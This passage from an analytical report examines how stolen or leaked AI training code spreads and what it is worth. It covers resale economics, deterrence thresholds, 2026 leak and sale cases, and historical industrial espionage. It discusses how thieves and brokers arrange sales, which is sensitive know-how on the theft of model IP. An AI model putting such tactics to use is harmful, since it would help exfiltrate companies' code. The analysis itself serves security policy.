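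With two users, by contrast, a third party would gain 3 from the code and the seller would lose 1, because the code's value to the seller falls from 4 to 3. Any price between 1 and 3 leaves both better off. The other existing user also loses 1 but receives nothing, so it would rather make the sale itself. With three users, the seller loses 0.5 from a sale and the buyer gains 2.5. Under these assumptions, code that reaches a second user is likely to reach a third and a fourth.

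A user sells if 2 × *v*(*k* + 1) is greater than *v*(*k*), because the buyer's gain then exceeds the seller's loss. The sole user therefore sells if *v*(2) is more than half of *v*(1). That could easily be true if the two parties do not compete. A company that sells chatbots in Brazil might lose little if a weather laboratory in Korea trained its models with the same code.

A sole user that looks ahead will be more cautious about selling. If everyone expects the code to reach four users in the end, the first user can expect to lose 7.5 rather than 6 by selling to a second, who will pay only about 2.5. Even if the sole user could sell to all three others at once and charge each the full 2.5, it would end up with 10, the same as before.

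A thief who cannot use the code gains nothing from it without selling it, so any price above zero leaves them better off, before accounting for legal risk. The thief also loses nothing when later sales reduce the code's value to earlier buyers. Polanski gives the example of a biotechnology company that creates a deadly virus and offers the know-how to rival countries. The company profits from every sale, even though each new buyer threatens the earlier ones.

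The first buyer may know this. A buyer who would pay the thief up to 10 if they believed the sale was exclusive would pay no more than 2.5 if they expected three more users.

Many holders can make some use of the code but cannot exploit it as fully as a buyer could. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one who lacks computing power and might sell to a better-resourced actor. Arrow made a similar point about inventors, who may not be able to exploit what they know as well as others could. In the example, a sole user who gets only half as much out of the code as the buyer would lose 3 by selling, while the buyer would gain 4, so they can agree on a price. The sole user keeps the code only if they can exploit it at least two-thirds as well as the buyer. A small start-up with stolen code from a leading company probably could not, unless it only wanted the code to fix one particular weakness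 in its own system.

### How much punishment stops a sale

Legal risk changes these results. A buyer or seller who has a chance *d* of being punished for a sale, and would lose *F* if punished, has an expected penalty of *d* × *F*. The sale goes ahead only if the buyer's gain exceeds the seller's loss by more than their combined expected penalties. In the last column of the table, only the seller risks punishment, and would lose 50 if punished.

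| Seller | Seller's loss | Buyer's gain | Expected penalty that stops the sale | Chance of punishment that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with no use for the code; buyer believes the sale is exclusive | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| Thief with no use for the code; buyer expects four users | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Sole user | 6 | 4 | None needed | None needed |
| One of two users | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4% |
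| One of three users | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 4% |

The thief is the hardest to deter, but has difficulty promising a buyer exclusivity. This lowers the price from 10 to 2.5, and the chance of punishment needed to stop the sale from 20% to 5%. Companies that already use the code have less to gain by selling it, so a modest risk of punishment is enough to deter them.

The code's age has a similar effect. If the code loses half its value, the possible gain from each sale also halves, but the prison sentence stays the same. An expected penalty of 1.5 would not stop one of two users from selling fresh code, when the combined gain is 2, but it would stop the same sale once the gain had fallen to 1.

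### Who would sell and who would keep

For a departing engineer, the most convenient buyer is a new employer. A higher salary or a quick promotion can serve as payment, so the engineer does not have to name a price or admit to having any files. Selling to strangers as well would bring in more money, but it would make the code less valuable to the employer on whom the engineer now depends. An engineer who has found a good job therefore has a reason to stop at one transfer. One who cannot find a good job is closer to the thief in the example, and risks only prison by selling again.

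A start-up founder who can use the code has good reason not to sell it, but needs money. Investors want evidence that the technology works, which brings back Arrow's paradox. Refusing to explain the technology risks losing the investment, but explaining it reveals part of the secret. Linwei Ding faced this problem when an investor wanted more technical detail. An investor that only wants a return has no reason to spread what it learns, but one that also owns shares in a competing laboratory does. The founder also has to hire engineers and let them read the code, and any of them may later leave.

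A large employer usually has much more to lose than the person it hired. Uber's settlement with Waymo was expensive, and anyone who bought a competitor's code from the company would be a witness who could start a similar dispute. Selling would also end the company's lead if no other outsider had the code, and would bring a low price if others did, so the company does better to use the code quietly or refuse it. The main exception is a company that supplies technology to a partner, as UMC did with Fujian Jinhua, because it can earn money from the technology without selling any files.

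Insights are harder for an employer to keep to itself. Arrow observed that using information productively reveals at least part of it, and that people spread it when they change jobs. Even if a company guards a stolen training recipe perfectly, the recipe may still spread when the engineers who worked with it leave.

A criminal seller, such as a hacker who has broken into a company, typically has no use for the code, no future in the industry and perhaps no fear of arrest in their own country. Buyers know that such a person gains from every sale, so they have reason to doubt a promise to sell the code only once. The seller can therefore ask one sceptical buyer for a high price or many buyers for a low one. The company that wrote the code may be the most interested buyer, since it loses most if the code spreads, but it has just as much reason to doubt a promise to delete the files.

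A broker who hopes to stay in business is more believable when promising to sell the code to only one user. Suppose a second sale would bring in 4, but would end future business worth 20 if the first customer discovered it. The broker then does better by keeping the promise whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%. A known broker can also test the code and vouch for it, which addresses the doubts about the seller that Leppälä describes.

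A reputable broker therefore makes stolen code more likely to reach someone who can pay for it, and less likely to reach many others. The thief still has a copy, however, and has no reputation to protect, so the broker can pay in instalments and stop if the code turns up elsewhere. Traders in software exploits (methods of breaking into computers through security flaws) have similar reasons to value exclusivity, because a flaw that many buyers know about is more likely to be repaired.

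An intelligence service is not usually trying to make money. It may obtain stolen code solely to give it to a laboratory in its own country, so at least one onward transfer is likely. Each further recipient could reveal how the service got the code, and so expose a source who might have supplied more. The service would have to get something valuable in return, such as intelligence from an ally, to justify that risk.

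Publication would be even less attractive to a state. Banerjee argues in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state's diplomatic relations would suffer if the world learned of its theft. The victim could easily recognise its own model, for example if it had built in a secret passphrase that triggers a particular response. The owner of published source code could recognise it at least as easily, by comparing it with the original.

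Banerjee also considers sales to other states. These states might pay more than $100 million for a leading model's weights, but Banerjee doubts that the weights are worth that much when free models are only a few months behind. The same doubt applies to code if published methods are nearly as good.

Among the holders discussed here, only an ideological leaker would prefer a thousand recipients to one good buyer, so a fall in the code's price does not deter them. Banerjee's example is an activist who believes AI models should be free for everyone and posts one online. One leaker can end the secrecy that all the other holders were paying for. Punishment can still deter leakers, but it works less well on someone who expects to stay anonymous or is willing to go to prison for a cause.

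### Where real holders depart from the models

Experiments suggest that competition between resellers reduces prices less than theory predicts. In *Two experiments on trading information goods in a network* (Hanaki, Kayaba and colleagues, 2021), 141 students at Osaka University traded in groups of three. One person started with information worth 100 points to each of the other two. In some rounds the first buyer could resell it to the remaining person, and in others only the original seller could sell.

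With resale, the students paid 47 points for the second sale, while theory predicted an average of about 15. They paid 54 for the first sale, against a prediction of 31, and practice did not bring prices down to the predicted levels. The original seller still lost from resale, earning 79 points on average instead of 102. Most of the benefit went to the first buyer, whose earnings rose from 48 to 69.

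In a second experiment, traders could see and respond to each other's offers. The price of the last sale fell substantially but stayed above the prediction, apparently because some buyers were generous. Students trading points for gift cards are very different from companies trading stolen code, and buyers seem unlikely to be generous to a thief. But competition could plausibly be weak in a secret market, where sellers may not know about each other. If it is, buying stolen code to resell it could be more profitable than Ali and colleagues' model implies.

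The worked example errs in the other direction by assuming that a seller can find a buyer. A thief has to approach people, and any of them may call the police. If one in ten does, and the thief loses 50 when punished, each approach carries an expected loss of 5. If one approach in four leads to a sale, even at the exclusive price of 10, each approach brings in only 2.5 on average. A thief facing these odds would approach only people they already trusted. This may help explain why very few of the thieves in the Carnegie Mellon cases stole to sell, and many took the material to a new job.

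Loyalty between friends can either spread a secret or contain it. *Circles of Trust* (Persson, Roketskiy and Lee, 2021) models information that loses value as more people learn it, in a network where friends care about each other. Selfish people in the model would tell nobody, so the information spreads only through friendship. Suppose a holder gains 3 when a friend learns the secret but loses 1 for every person who learns it. Telling one friend leaves the holder with a net gain of 2, but if that friend tells three people the holder doesn't know, the holder ends up with a net loss of 1 and would have done better to keep the secret. A sensible holder therefore considers whom a friend trusts before telling them.

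Persson and colleagues also showed that two holders of a secret can keep each other quiet, because each can threaten to tell their own friends if the other talks. This threat is weaker when the secret can be sold. In the worked example, suppose one of two users will respond to any sale by selling to a fourth party. The other user then loses 1.5 instead of 1 by selling, and a buyer who foresees the response will pay at most 2.5. The seller and buyer can still agree on any price between 1.5 and 2.5.

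An expected penalty only partly accounts for fear. Someone with a career and a family may refuse any price for a sale that carries a 1% chance of prison. The example also assumes no penalty for keeping the code, but knowingly possessing stolen trade secrets is itself a crime. A frightened engineer with no use for the files may gain most by deleting them, which ends the chain.

Stolen code can spread through carelessness, without anyone deciding to pass it on. An engineer at a start-up may upload the wrong folder to a public website, or a contractor may lose a laptop. Even a company with every reason to keep the code to itself may have dozens of people working with it every day, and any of them could make such a mistake.

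## What happened when stolen or leaked code was sold or posted online

In theory, a thief selling stolen code will struggle to prove that it is good and to convince a buyer that nobody else will get it. In 2026 a group of hackers tried to sell stolen code on criminal forums, where journalists could read the offers. Such offers show what sellers ask for and promise, but rarely whether anyone paid.

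### Mistral AI's code

Mistral AI is a French company that makes large language models. In May 2026 a loose group of hackers called TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's private code repositories, roughly five gigabytes, for $25,000. The group had hidden malicious code in free software that many companies use, and that code collected passwords and other credentials from developers' computers. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TeamPCP described the repositories as code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. The group wanted a single buyer, would consider lower offers and invited Mistral to bid. It threatened to release everything for free if nobody bought the code within a week.

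Mistral confirmed that the hackers had got into a code-management system, but said they had not compromised its hosted services, its users' data, or its research and testing environments. According to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*, the company also said they had reached only non-critical repositories. Mistral AI's security notice, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), attributes the incident to one developer's device and does not mention stolen repositories.

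The file names in the offer only partly support Mistral's description. Two of them, "mistral-inference-internal" and "mistral-finetune-internal", suggest code for running and adapting models. Others refer to a finance assistant, a customer-service tool and a tender involving the drug company Pfizer. A sample from the hackers contained code for subscriptions and billing. Mistral already publishes free tools called mistral-inference and mistral-finetune, and the internal versions may contain valuable improvements or may hardly differ from the public ones.

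No buyer has come forward, and there is no confirmed report that TeamPCP carried out its threat. But in mid-September, a seller called "mrwho" advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Mistral denied any intrusion. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the names of the repositories on sale overlapped with those from May. Mistral's denial could be true even if the code was genuine, because the seller may have had a copy from the earlier theft.

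The seller, mrwho, was probably not one of the two alleged TeamPCP members whom Australian police had arrested on 26 August. Both were refused bail, according to *The Fall of TeamPCP* (2026) by the security firm Pluto Security. If mrwho had the real code, it may have come from another member of the group, someone who bought it in May, or someone who stole it from TeamPCP. But mrwho may also have had nothing to sell, since some of the repository names had been public since May and a scammer could have copied them into a new advertisement.

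In the Risky Business podcast interview *Brian Krebs on TeamPCP Arrests* (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs said that a member of the rival group ShinyHunters had recently downloaded data that TeamPCP had stolen, after a TeamPCP associate invited them in. ShinyHunters then shared material with the police and security researchers. Krebs did not say whether it included Mistral's code. If it did, several more parties got the code without anyone paying for it.

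### The same group's offer of GitHub's code

Later in May, TeamPCP offered to sell the internal code of the code-hosting service GitHub for at least $50,000, again promising to sell to only one buyer. The group said it would "shred" its own copy after the sale, or leak the code for free if nobody bought it, according to The Hacker News (2026). To prove it had the code, it published a list of repository names and offered samples to interested buyers, according to *TeamPCP GitHub Breach* (2026) by the security company SOCRadar.

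GitHub soon confirmed most of the claim. Its *Investigation update* (2026) states that the hackers took internal repositories and that their count of about 3,800 repositories was "directionally consistent" with GitHub's findings. GitHub had no evidence that they had reached customers' repositories.

Another criminal group, LAPSUS$, then joined the sale, and the price rose to $95,000. On 13 June LAPSUS$ advertised the repositories again, according to Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included*. The group wanted the highest private bid and threatened to publish the code if nobody bought it. The two groups had apparently neither found a good buyer nor carried out the May threat. But they could also have sold one copy privately and kept advertising another, a risk that any buyer should worry about.

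TeamPCP had passed on stolen data before. The website trackr.live, a minor source, reports that LAPSUS$ published data TeamPCP had taken from the security company Checkmarx, and that ShinyHunters sold data TeamPCP had taken from the European Commission. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Confirms Breach of Internal Repositories* also describes partnerships between TeamPCP and other criminal groups, including LAPSUS$. A buyer therefore had little reason to believe that TeamPCP could deliver the only copy.

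Members of TeamPCP may also have kept separate copies. A Google analyst told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the group was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" and not a structured gang. If several members had copies, deleting one would have changed very little.

GitHub replaced its most important passwords and keys within about a day of the theft. Replacing credentials makes the stolen copies useless, but it doesn't stop the stolen code from being sold or shared. It probably also lowered the price of the code, since criminals often want a company's repositories for the passwords inside them.

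### Why the code was so cheap

TeamPCP asked about $56 for each Mistral repository. It asked about $13 for each of GitHub's repositories at first, and $25 after LAPSUS$ joined. No sale is known, so buyers may have thought even these prices were too high.

One explanation is that Mistral's code was peripheral. The company's statement, the billing sample and the many repositories for customer projects all support this. But TeamPCP asked even less per repository for the internal code of GitHub's main platform, which is central to GitHub, so this is probably not the full explanation.

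Doubts about whether the code was genuine probably mattered less. After GitHub confirmed the theft, a buyer could be fairly confident that the code was real, but the price only roughly doubled, and part of that increase may have been LAPSUS$'s share. Doubts about usefulness are harder to remove. A buyer might know that files came from Mistral without knowing whether they included a complete and current training pipeline. Someone who would pay $1 million for such a pipeline, and thought there was a 1 in 40 chance that the files included one, would offer $25,000.

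Legal risk rules out many of the buyers who could use the code. A competing AI company has the chips and engineers to benefit from Mistral's training methods, but buying the code could damage its reputation, a court could seize its assets, and its employees might report the purchase. Most criminals have less to fear from a lawsuit but do not train large models. A state laboratory might be able to use the code and have little fear of the courts, but an intelligence service would probably dislike a sale that the victim, the police and journalists were watching.

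The terms of the sale also kept the price down. Anyone who only wanted to read Mistral's code could wait a week and might get it for free. Paying made sense only for someone, such as Mistral, who wanted to keep the code from others. But Mistral had little reason to trust a group that shared what it stole with other criminals, and may really have thought the repositories were unimportant.

TeamPCP may not have tried very hard to get a good price. Its alleged leader, who called himself Ellis, told Krebs that he had earned about $20,000 from the group's activities and that money was never the point. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that police charged a 21-year-old, whom Krebs identifies as Ellis, with dealing with criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more. He may have understated his earnings, or some of the money may have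 been for others. Police also estimate that the campaign stole more than 500,000 credentials, so source code may have been a by-product that the group was willing to sell cheaply.

The price was probably low because it was unclear how useful the code would be, and the people best able to use it could not safely buy it. The price is therefore a poor guide to what a leading company's complete training code would be worth to a buyer who could use it in secret. It is better evidence of how little a thief can expect to earn by advertising stolen code on a forum.

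### The accidental release of Claude Code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, an application that uses its models to write and edit software. The company had uploaded the original code with an update, instead of only the finished program. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the release contained about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed.

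This code was for an application, not for training models, and it included no weights. Much of it was the "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do. A competitor could learn from how Anthropic built it. However, OpenAI and Google had already published the code of similar tools, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, so competitors could already learn some of the same lessons lawfully.

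A post on X drew attention to the files, and people copied them to GitHub within hours. Early press reports counted more than 41,500 forks (linked copies) of a single repository. The count is only a rough guide to how many people had the code. The repository's owner soon replaced the original with a rewrite, so some forks may contain only that. But the count also leaves out everyone who downloaded the code to a private computer or copied it to another website.

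Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright takedown notice. GitHub's public record shows that it disabled about 8,100 repositories in response. Many of these were harmless, because the repository named in the notice was connected to one Anthropic had published itself. The company withdrew most of the notice the next day, leaving it in force for one repository and 96 forks. The takedown removed some easily found copies, but it could not affect files people had already saved elsewhere.

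Rewrites were even harder to stop. Sigrid Jin, a developer, used AI tools to rewrite the code in another programming language within hours, under the name "claw-code". According to the project's page, 50,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it within two hours. Copyright protects a program's text, not its methods, so a takedown notice does not easily cover new code that works the same way. It is less clear whether this applies when an AI tool has translated the original.

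Anthropic's copyright claim may also be weak for parts of the original. *When Proprietary Code Escapes*, a guide to such leaks by the American law firm Venable, argues that copyright does not protect largely AI-generated code. A few months earlier, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said that the tool had written all of his contributions to it over the previous month. Trade-secret law may not help much either, because wide disclosure can end a secret's protection entirely, according to Venable.

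Training code would probably attract fewer people than Claude Code did. Claude Code was popular with software developers, who could run a copy or a rewrite on an ordinary computer if they had access to a model. Far fewer people have enough chips to use a large company's training pipeline. But training code is just as easy to copy, and many people would save it out of curiosity or in the hope of using it later, so the number of holders could rise quickly even if very few of them could use it.

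In May the code of TeamPCP's own self-spreading malware appeared online, and the group offered $1,000 to whoever could carry out the largest attack with it. According to Pluto Security, a separate group had built tools on that code and used them against the software company Red Hat by 1 June. Anyone with some skill and a computer could use the malware, so little slowed its spread after publication.

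In the best-known earlier leak from an AI company, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on the forum 4chan in March 2023. Meta had offered the model only to approved researchers. The leak did not include Meta's training code.

### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

The best-documented sale of an employer's secrets through a broker involves hacking tools, not AI. Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence company L3Harris that develops such tools for the US government and its close allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty in federal court in Washington to two counts of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department said he had stolen at least eight components between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker. The broker, which the US Treasury later identified as Operation Zero, advertised that it resold such tools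 to customers including the Russian government. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

Williams used a false name but signed written contracts. According to prosecutors, the first sale was for $240,000, and the broker promised to pay more once it had confirmed that the tool worked, and to pay for technical support afterwards. He then agreed to sell seven more components for a total of $4 million, but had received only about $1.3 million by the time he was caught. The government put his employer's loss at $35 million, about 27 times what he received.

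This arrangement eased several of the difficulties thieves face when they sell information. The broker could test a tool before paying in full, so it did not have to trust a stranger's description. Payments for support gave Williams a reason to keep the broker satisfied, and he could provide that support because he still worked at Trenchant and understood its products. But he had no safe way to make the broker pay what it owed.

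Williams's convictions were not for economic espionage, even though the buyer advertised the Russian government as a customer, so a count of espionage convictions would not include his case.

### Who else obtained the tools

The Treasury said that Operation Zero sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, which the Treasury did not name. Prosecutors also told the court that Williams had recognised code used by a South Korean broker as code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. It is not publicly known how the South Korean broker got the code, or whether it was the user that the Treasury meant. Operation Zero has said that it sells only to Russian organisations. If that is true, one of its customers must have passed the code on, or someone must have copied it from them.

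Some people have connected Williams to a toolkit for hacking iPhones called Coruna. Google's threat intelligence group, which investigates hacking campaigns, described it in March 2026. Google had observed three users in 2025:

1. Early in the year, a customer of a commercial surveillance company used parts of it.
2. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it against people in Ukraine.
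3. Late in the year, a criminal group operating from China used the complete toolkit to make money.

Google said it did not know how Coruna had passed between these users, but it said the tool's spread suggested an active market for "second hand" tools. Google did not name Trenchant or Williams. The news site TechCrunch then reported that two former L3Harris employees said Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. If they are right, Williams's sales were quite plausibly involved, since he sold Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker and a suspected Russian group later used Coruna.

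This evidence is still circumstantial, and it does not establish that any of the eight components Williams sold were part of Coruna. One of Trenchant's lawful customers could have lost control of the toolkit, or someone could have captured a copy when it was used in an attack. For example, someone who is 80% sure that Trenchant made Coruna, and 70% sure that it escaped through Williams if so, should be only 56% sure that he was the source.

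Even if Williams had nothing to do with Coruna, Google's findings are good evidence that a secret hacking tool can reach several unrelated users within a year. It is less certain that each user bought the tool, because Google did not see a price or a contract.

Coruna may have spread partly because it was old. It worked only on iPhones with software from December 2023 or earlier, so it was already out of date when Google found it. A spy agency loses little by letting others have a tool that fails on new phones, while a criminal may still find enough old phones to make a profit. Similarly, a company or state with a stolen AI training method might guard it less closely after developing a better one. More groups would then have the old method, though it would be worth less to each of them.

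### Which pattern fits a departing researcher

These cases follow three patterns: public release, a sale the seller promises will be exclusive, and resale through a broker. The table counts holders other than the owner.

| | Public release | Sale promised as exclusive | Resale through a broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | Claude Code | Mistral's and GitHub's repositories | Trenchant's hacking tools |
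| Price | Free | $25,000 to $95,000 asked; no confirmed sale | About $1.3 million received |
| Known spread | Probably thousands of holders within a day | LAPSUS$ joined the GitHub sale; the September seller of Mistral's code may have had a copy | Williams, Operation Zero and at least one more |
| When outsiders learned of it | Within hours | Within days of the theft | Years after the first sale |
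| What could limit further spread | Very little | Sellers keeping their promise to delete their copies | Each holder's wish to protect the tool's value and its own secrecy |

A promised exclusive sale differs from resale through a broker mainly in what the seller says. TeamPCP promised buyers the only copy, but it had partners who might have had copies too. Operation Zero, a broker, made its money from resale. A seller's ability to keep others out is a better guide to how many parties will eventually hold the code than a promise of exclusivity.

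A departing researcher's private copy is most like the tools Williams had before his first sale. In both cases, one trusted insider has the files, knows what they are for and has not told anyone. TeamPCP, by contrast, had partners, rivals and an audience from the start. In the Claude Code case, anyone could download the files before Anthropic corrected its mistake. A private copy stays with one person until the researcher shares it, someone steals it or it gets out by accident.

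If the researcher did decide to sell, a public forum would be a poor choice because the former employer would probably recognise its code and could check its logs for who had copied it. A private sale to a broker would be safer for the seller, and outsiders might not learn about it for years.

But the researcher would find it harder than Williams did to get a good price. In 2023 Operation Zero publicly offered up to $20 million for tools to hack phones, but no broker is known to advertise prices for AI training code. A buyer can test a hacking tool on a phone, but may need thousands of chips to find out whether a large training pipeline works as promised. Someone who has left the company also cannot supply updates, so a buyer would have much less reason to agree to continuing payments for support like those Williams arranged.

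The comparison to Williams applies mainly to researchers who are looking for a buyer, and very few of the thieves in the Carnegie Mellon cases were looking for one.

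## What a recipient can do with a stolen codebase, and for how long

Anyone who obtains a stolen codebase still has to make it work, whether they bought it, got it from a friend or hired the person who took it. Training a model with it can take weeks, and the result may be worse than the original company's model.

### What a recipient needs besides the code

Chips are usually the largest expense, and the number required keeps rising. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train the leading models grows about fivefold a year. Analysts estimated that even DeepSeek, an efficient Chinese developer, had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The company reported a computing cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model, but that covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. Someone with a finished training recipe could skip many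 of those experiments but would still need chips for the final run.

A training script names the datasets it reads but does not contain them. A recipient can collect text from the public web, but the company may also have licensed books or paid experts to write example answers. The codebase probably includes programs for cleaning and selecting data, which would help a recipient prepare its own data.

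The recipient also needs people who can work out why a training run is failing. Even published designs can be hard to reproduce. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one commenter recalls that getting Google's free model Gemma to work properly took considerable effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation. Organisations in other fields have had the same trouble with their own technology. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes how the US Navy tried to reproduce Fogbank, a material for refurbishing nuclear warheads. Few records of the process existed, and most of the people who understood it had left. The work took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

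### The case for high value and the case for low value

The main reason to think stolen code is valuable is that its holder can apply a good training method to every later model. The code may also show which ideas failed, which could save a competitor a lot of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each one-percent improvement took about 16 hours of human work. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. A recipient with a company's code, old experiments and notes could avoid many of these failures.

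The main reason to think stolen code has little value is that much of it fits only one company's machines and staff. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, and a pipeline built for them relies on software that is of little use on other hardware. A recipient with Nvidia chips would have to rewrite the parts that divide work among chips, and settings that worked well on Google's machines might work badly on the recipient's.

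The disagreement is about where a company's lead comes from. Theft could erase much of the lead if it comes mostly from ideas that someone can extract from the code, but would do much less if it comes from a large system that only its builders understand. Researchers have found historical evidence for both possibilities.

### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept electronic records of the scientific and technical information its informants in the West supplied. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records to estimate how much the espionage helped the East German economy. Glitz and Meyersson explain the method in detail in their 2017 working paper.

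The records cover 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. Each has a date, a source and keywords such as "Microelectronics". The researchers used the keywords to match items to 16 industries, then compared each industry's productivity (its output from a given amount of labour and equipment) in East and West Germany. They tested whether the gap narrowed over the next three years in industries that had received more stolen information relative to their output, accounting for patent applications in both countries and the initial size of the gap.

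An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of stolen information narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF (2022), an American think tank, summarizing the published study. Without any espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper's figures imply that East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989, so without espionage it would have been about 30% as productive.

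The Stasi might have sent spies into industries that were going to catch up anyway, which would make espionage look more useful than it was. To check this, the researchers looked at information from informants who were already active in 1970, before the Stasi could react to later developments, and at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger estimates of espionage's benefit than the main one. The stolen information also had no clear effect on the productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other countries, which did not receive it. The data cover only 16 industries, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

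Most of the benefit came from a few items. The Stasi gave its highest grade to only 2.8% of the items it graded, and each of these had an estimated effect about 70 times that of an average item. Espionage also helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level. In the quarter of cases furthest behind West Germany, the researchers could not distinguish its effect from zero, presumably because East German engineers could not use what they received.

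The Stasi's huge espionage programme narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany in computers and electronics, but did not close it. This industry mattered most to the Stasi, accounting for about two-thirds of the items that researchers could match to an industry. West German productivity there was still 416% higher than East Germany's in 1989, but would have been 562% higher without the espionage. Industries that received more stolen information also applied for fewer patents, so espionage seems to have replaced some original research.

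In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples for a one-megabit memory chip, but an informant called "Joker" did not obtain the technology until September 1988. An AI company's training code would have changed a great deal in those 22 months.

### Why stolen plans did not quickly produce a stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli compared two attempts to copy an advanced weapon. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had little more than ten years' experience of building modern warships, but it built comparable ships within three to five years. Some German technology was better. For example, six-inch German armour protected about as well as eight-inch British armour.

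The other weapon was the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for stealth aircraft. China also recruited engineers from Western aerospace companies and obtained the wreck of an older American stealth plane. Yet its own fighter, the J-20, entered service only in 2017, about 20 years after work on it began. The J-20 was easier to detect from the sides and rear than the F-22, and its engines were weaker, even though China had spent about $22 billion developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015.

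Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. To copy one, a country needs specialised laboratories, machines and staff, which they call absorptive capacity. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The knowledge is also spread across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a defector could have explained only a small part of it. Even the United States, six years after stopping F-22 production, estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion.

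The J-20 case is weaker evidence about the value of theft than the East German study, because nobody knows how long the aircraft would have taken to develop without the stolen designs. China started with experience of only much older Soviet aircraft, so the theft may have saved it many years. The account also ends in early 2019, and China has since built the J-20 in large numbers and fitted it with its own engines. The stolen plans did not let China produce a copy quickly, but they may still have helped it catch up eventually.

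### Which of these AI code resembles

AI code is in some ways even easier to copy than a battleship. A copied file is exact, and making one doesn't require a factory. Engineers at different AI companies use similar programming languages, read the same papers and often move between employers. A rival AI company could run stolen code with its existing chips and staff, much as Germany could build battleships with its existing steel and chemical industries. The company could also test a small change in hours, whereas a new jet engine takes years to develop.

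A very large training run is more like the F-22, because it depends on thousands of chips and many programs working together, and a small error in one part can spoil the result. The people who built it may know why a strange setting is necessary but never have written the reason down. A recipient might therefore copy a better way of selecting data in a week but take months to get the whole pipeline running.

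The East German results suggest that a laboratory already close to the frontier would benefit most, and from only a few of the files. They also suggest that a government trying to build an AI industry from almost nothing would benefit less, even from a complete codebase, because it might lack much of what else it needs.

### How far AI agents lower the barrier

AI agents can now search a repository as dense as OpenAI's, according to the Reuters investigation that NDTV carried. They also make code easier to rewrite. A developer used AI tools to translate the leaked Claude Code into another programming language within hours, but adapting a training pipeline to different chips would be harder.

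Code that passes its tests may still be poor. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a standard benchmark. This is a serious problem for a training pipeline, because a subtle mistake may not stop the program and may instead produce a slightly worse model after weeks of expensive computing.

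METR also asked six AI models to improve a highly optimised version of the NanoGPT speedrun, with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, The Decoder reports. Companies have since released stronger models. The experiment tested whether AI could invent something new, which is harder than moving existing code to new hardware. When moving code, an agent can run the original and new versions side by side and look for the first difference in their results, but only if the recipient has hardware that runs the original.

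Companies report larger gains. METR (2026) cites a self-reported estimate that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made staff about four times as productive, and a report that they merged eight times as many lines of code. It warns that neither figure translates easily into faster research. A recipient would also be working with unfamiliar code, without colleagues who know it.

AI agents will probably shorten the work of putting a stolen codebase to use from months to weeks, if the recipient already has suitable chips and experienced engineers. They help much less with obtaining chips or missing data, and somebody still has to pay for large test runs. If the recipient uses a commercial model to read the stolen code, the company that runs the model might notice.

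### How quickly the advantage fades

Suppose a recipient's methods are 9 months behind a company's when a thief copies the code, and the recipient needs 4 months to put the code to use. It would have made 4 months of progress in that time anyway, so the code moves it forward by 5 months. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every 8 months, the code reduces the computing power the recipient needs by a factor of 2^(5/8), or about 1.5. A $100 million training run with the stolen code would achieve as much as a $154 million run with the recipient's own methods.

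More generally, let *L* be the recipient's lag in months when the thief copies the code, *m* the time before the recipient gets it, *d* the time needed to put it to use, and *H* the halving time. The gain is

2^((*L* − *m* − *d*)/*H*),

as long as *L* is greater than *m* + *d*. Otherwise the recipient would have done just as well without the code. The table uses a halving time of 8 months.

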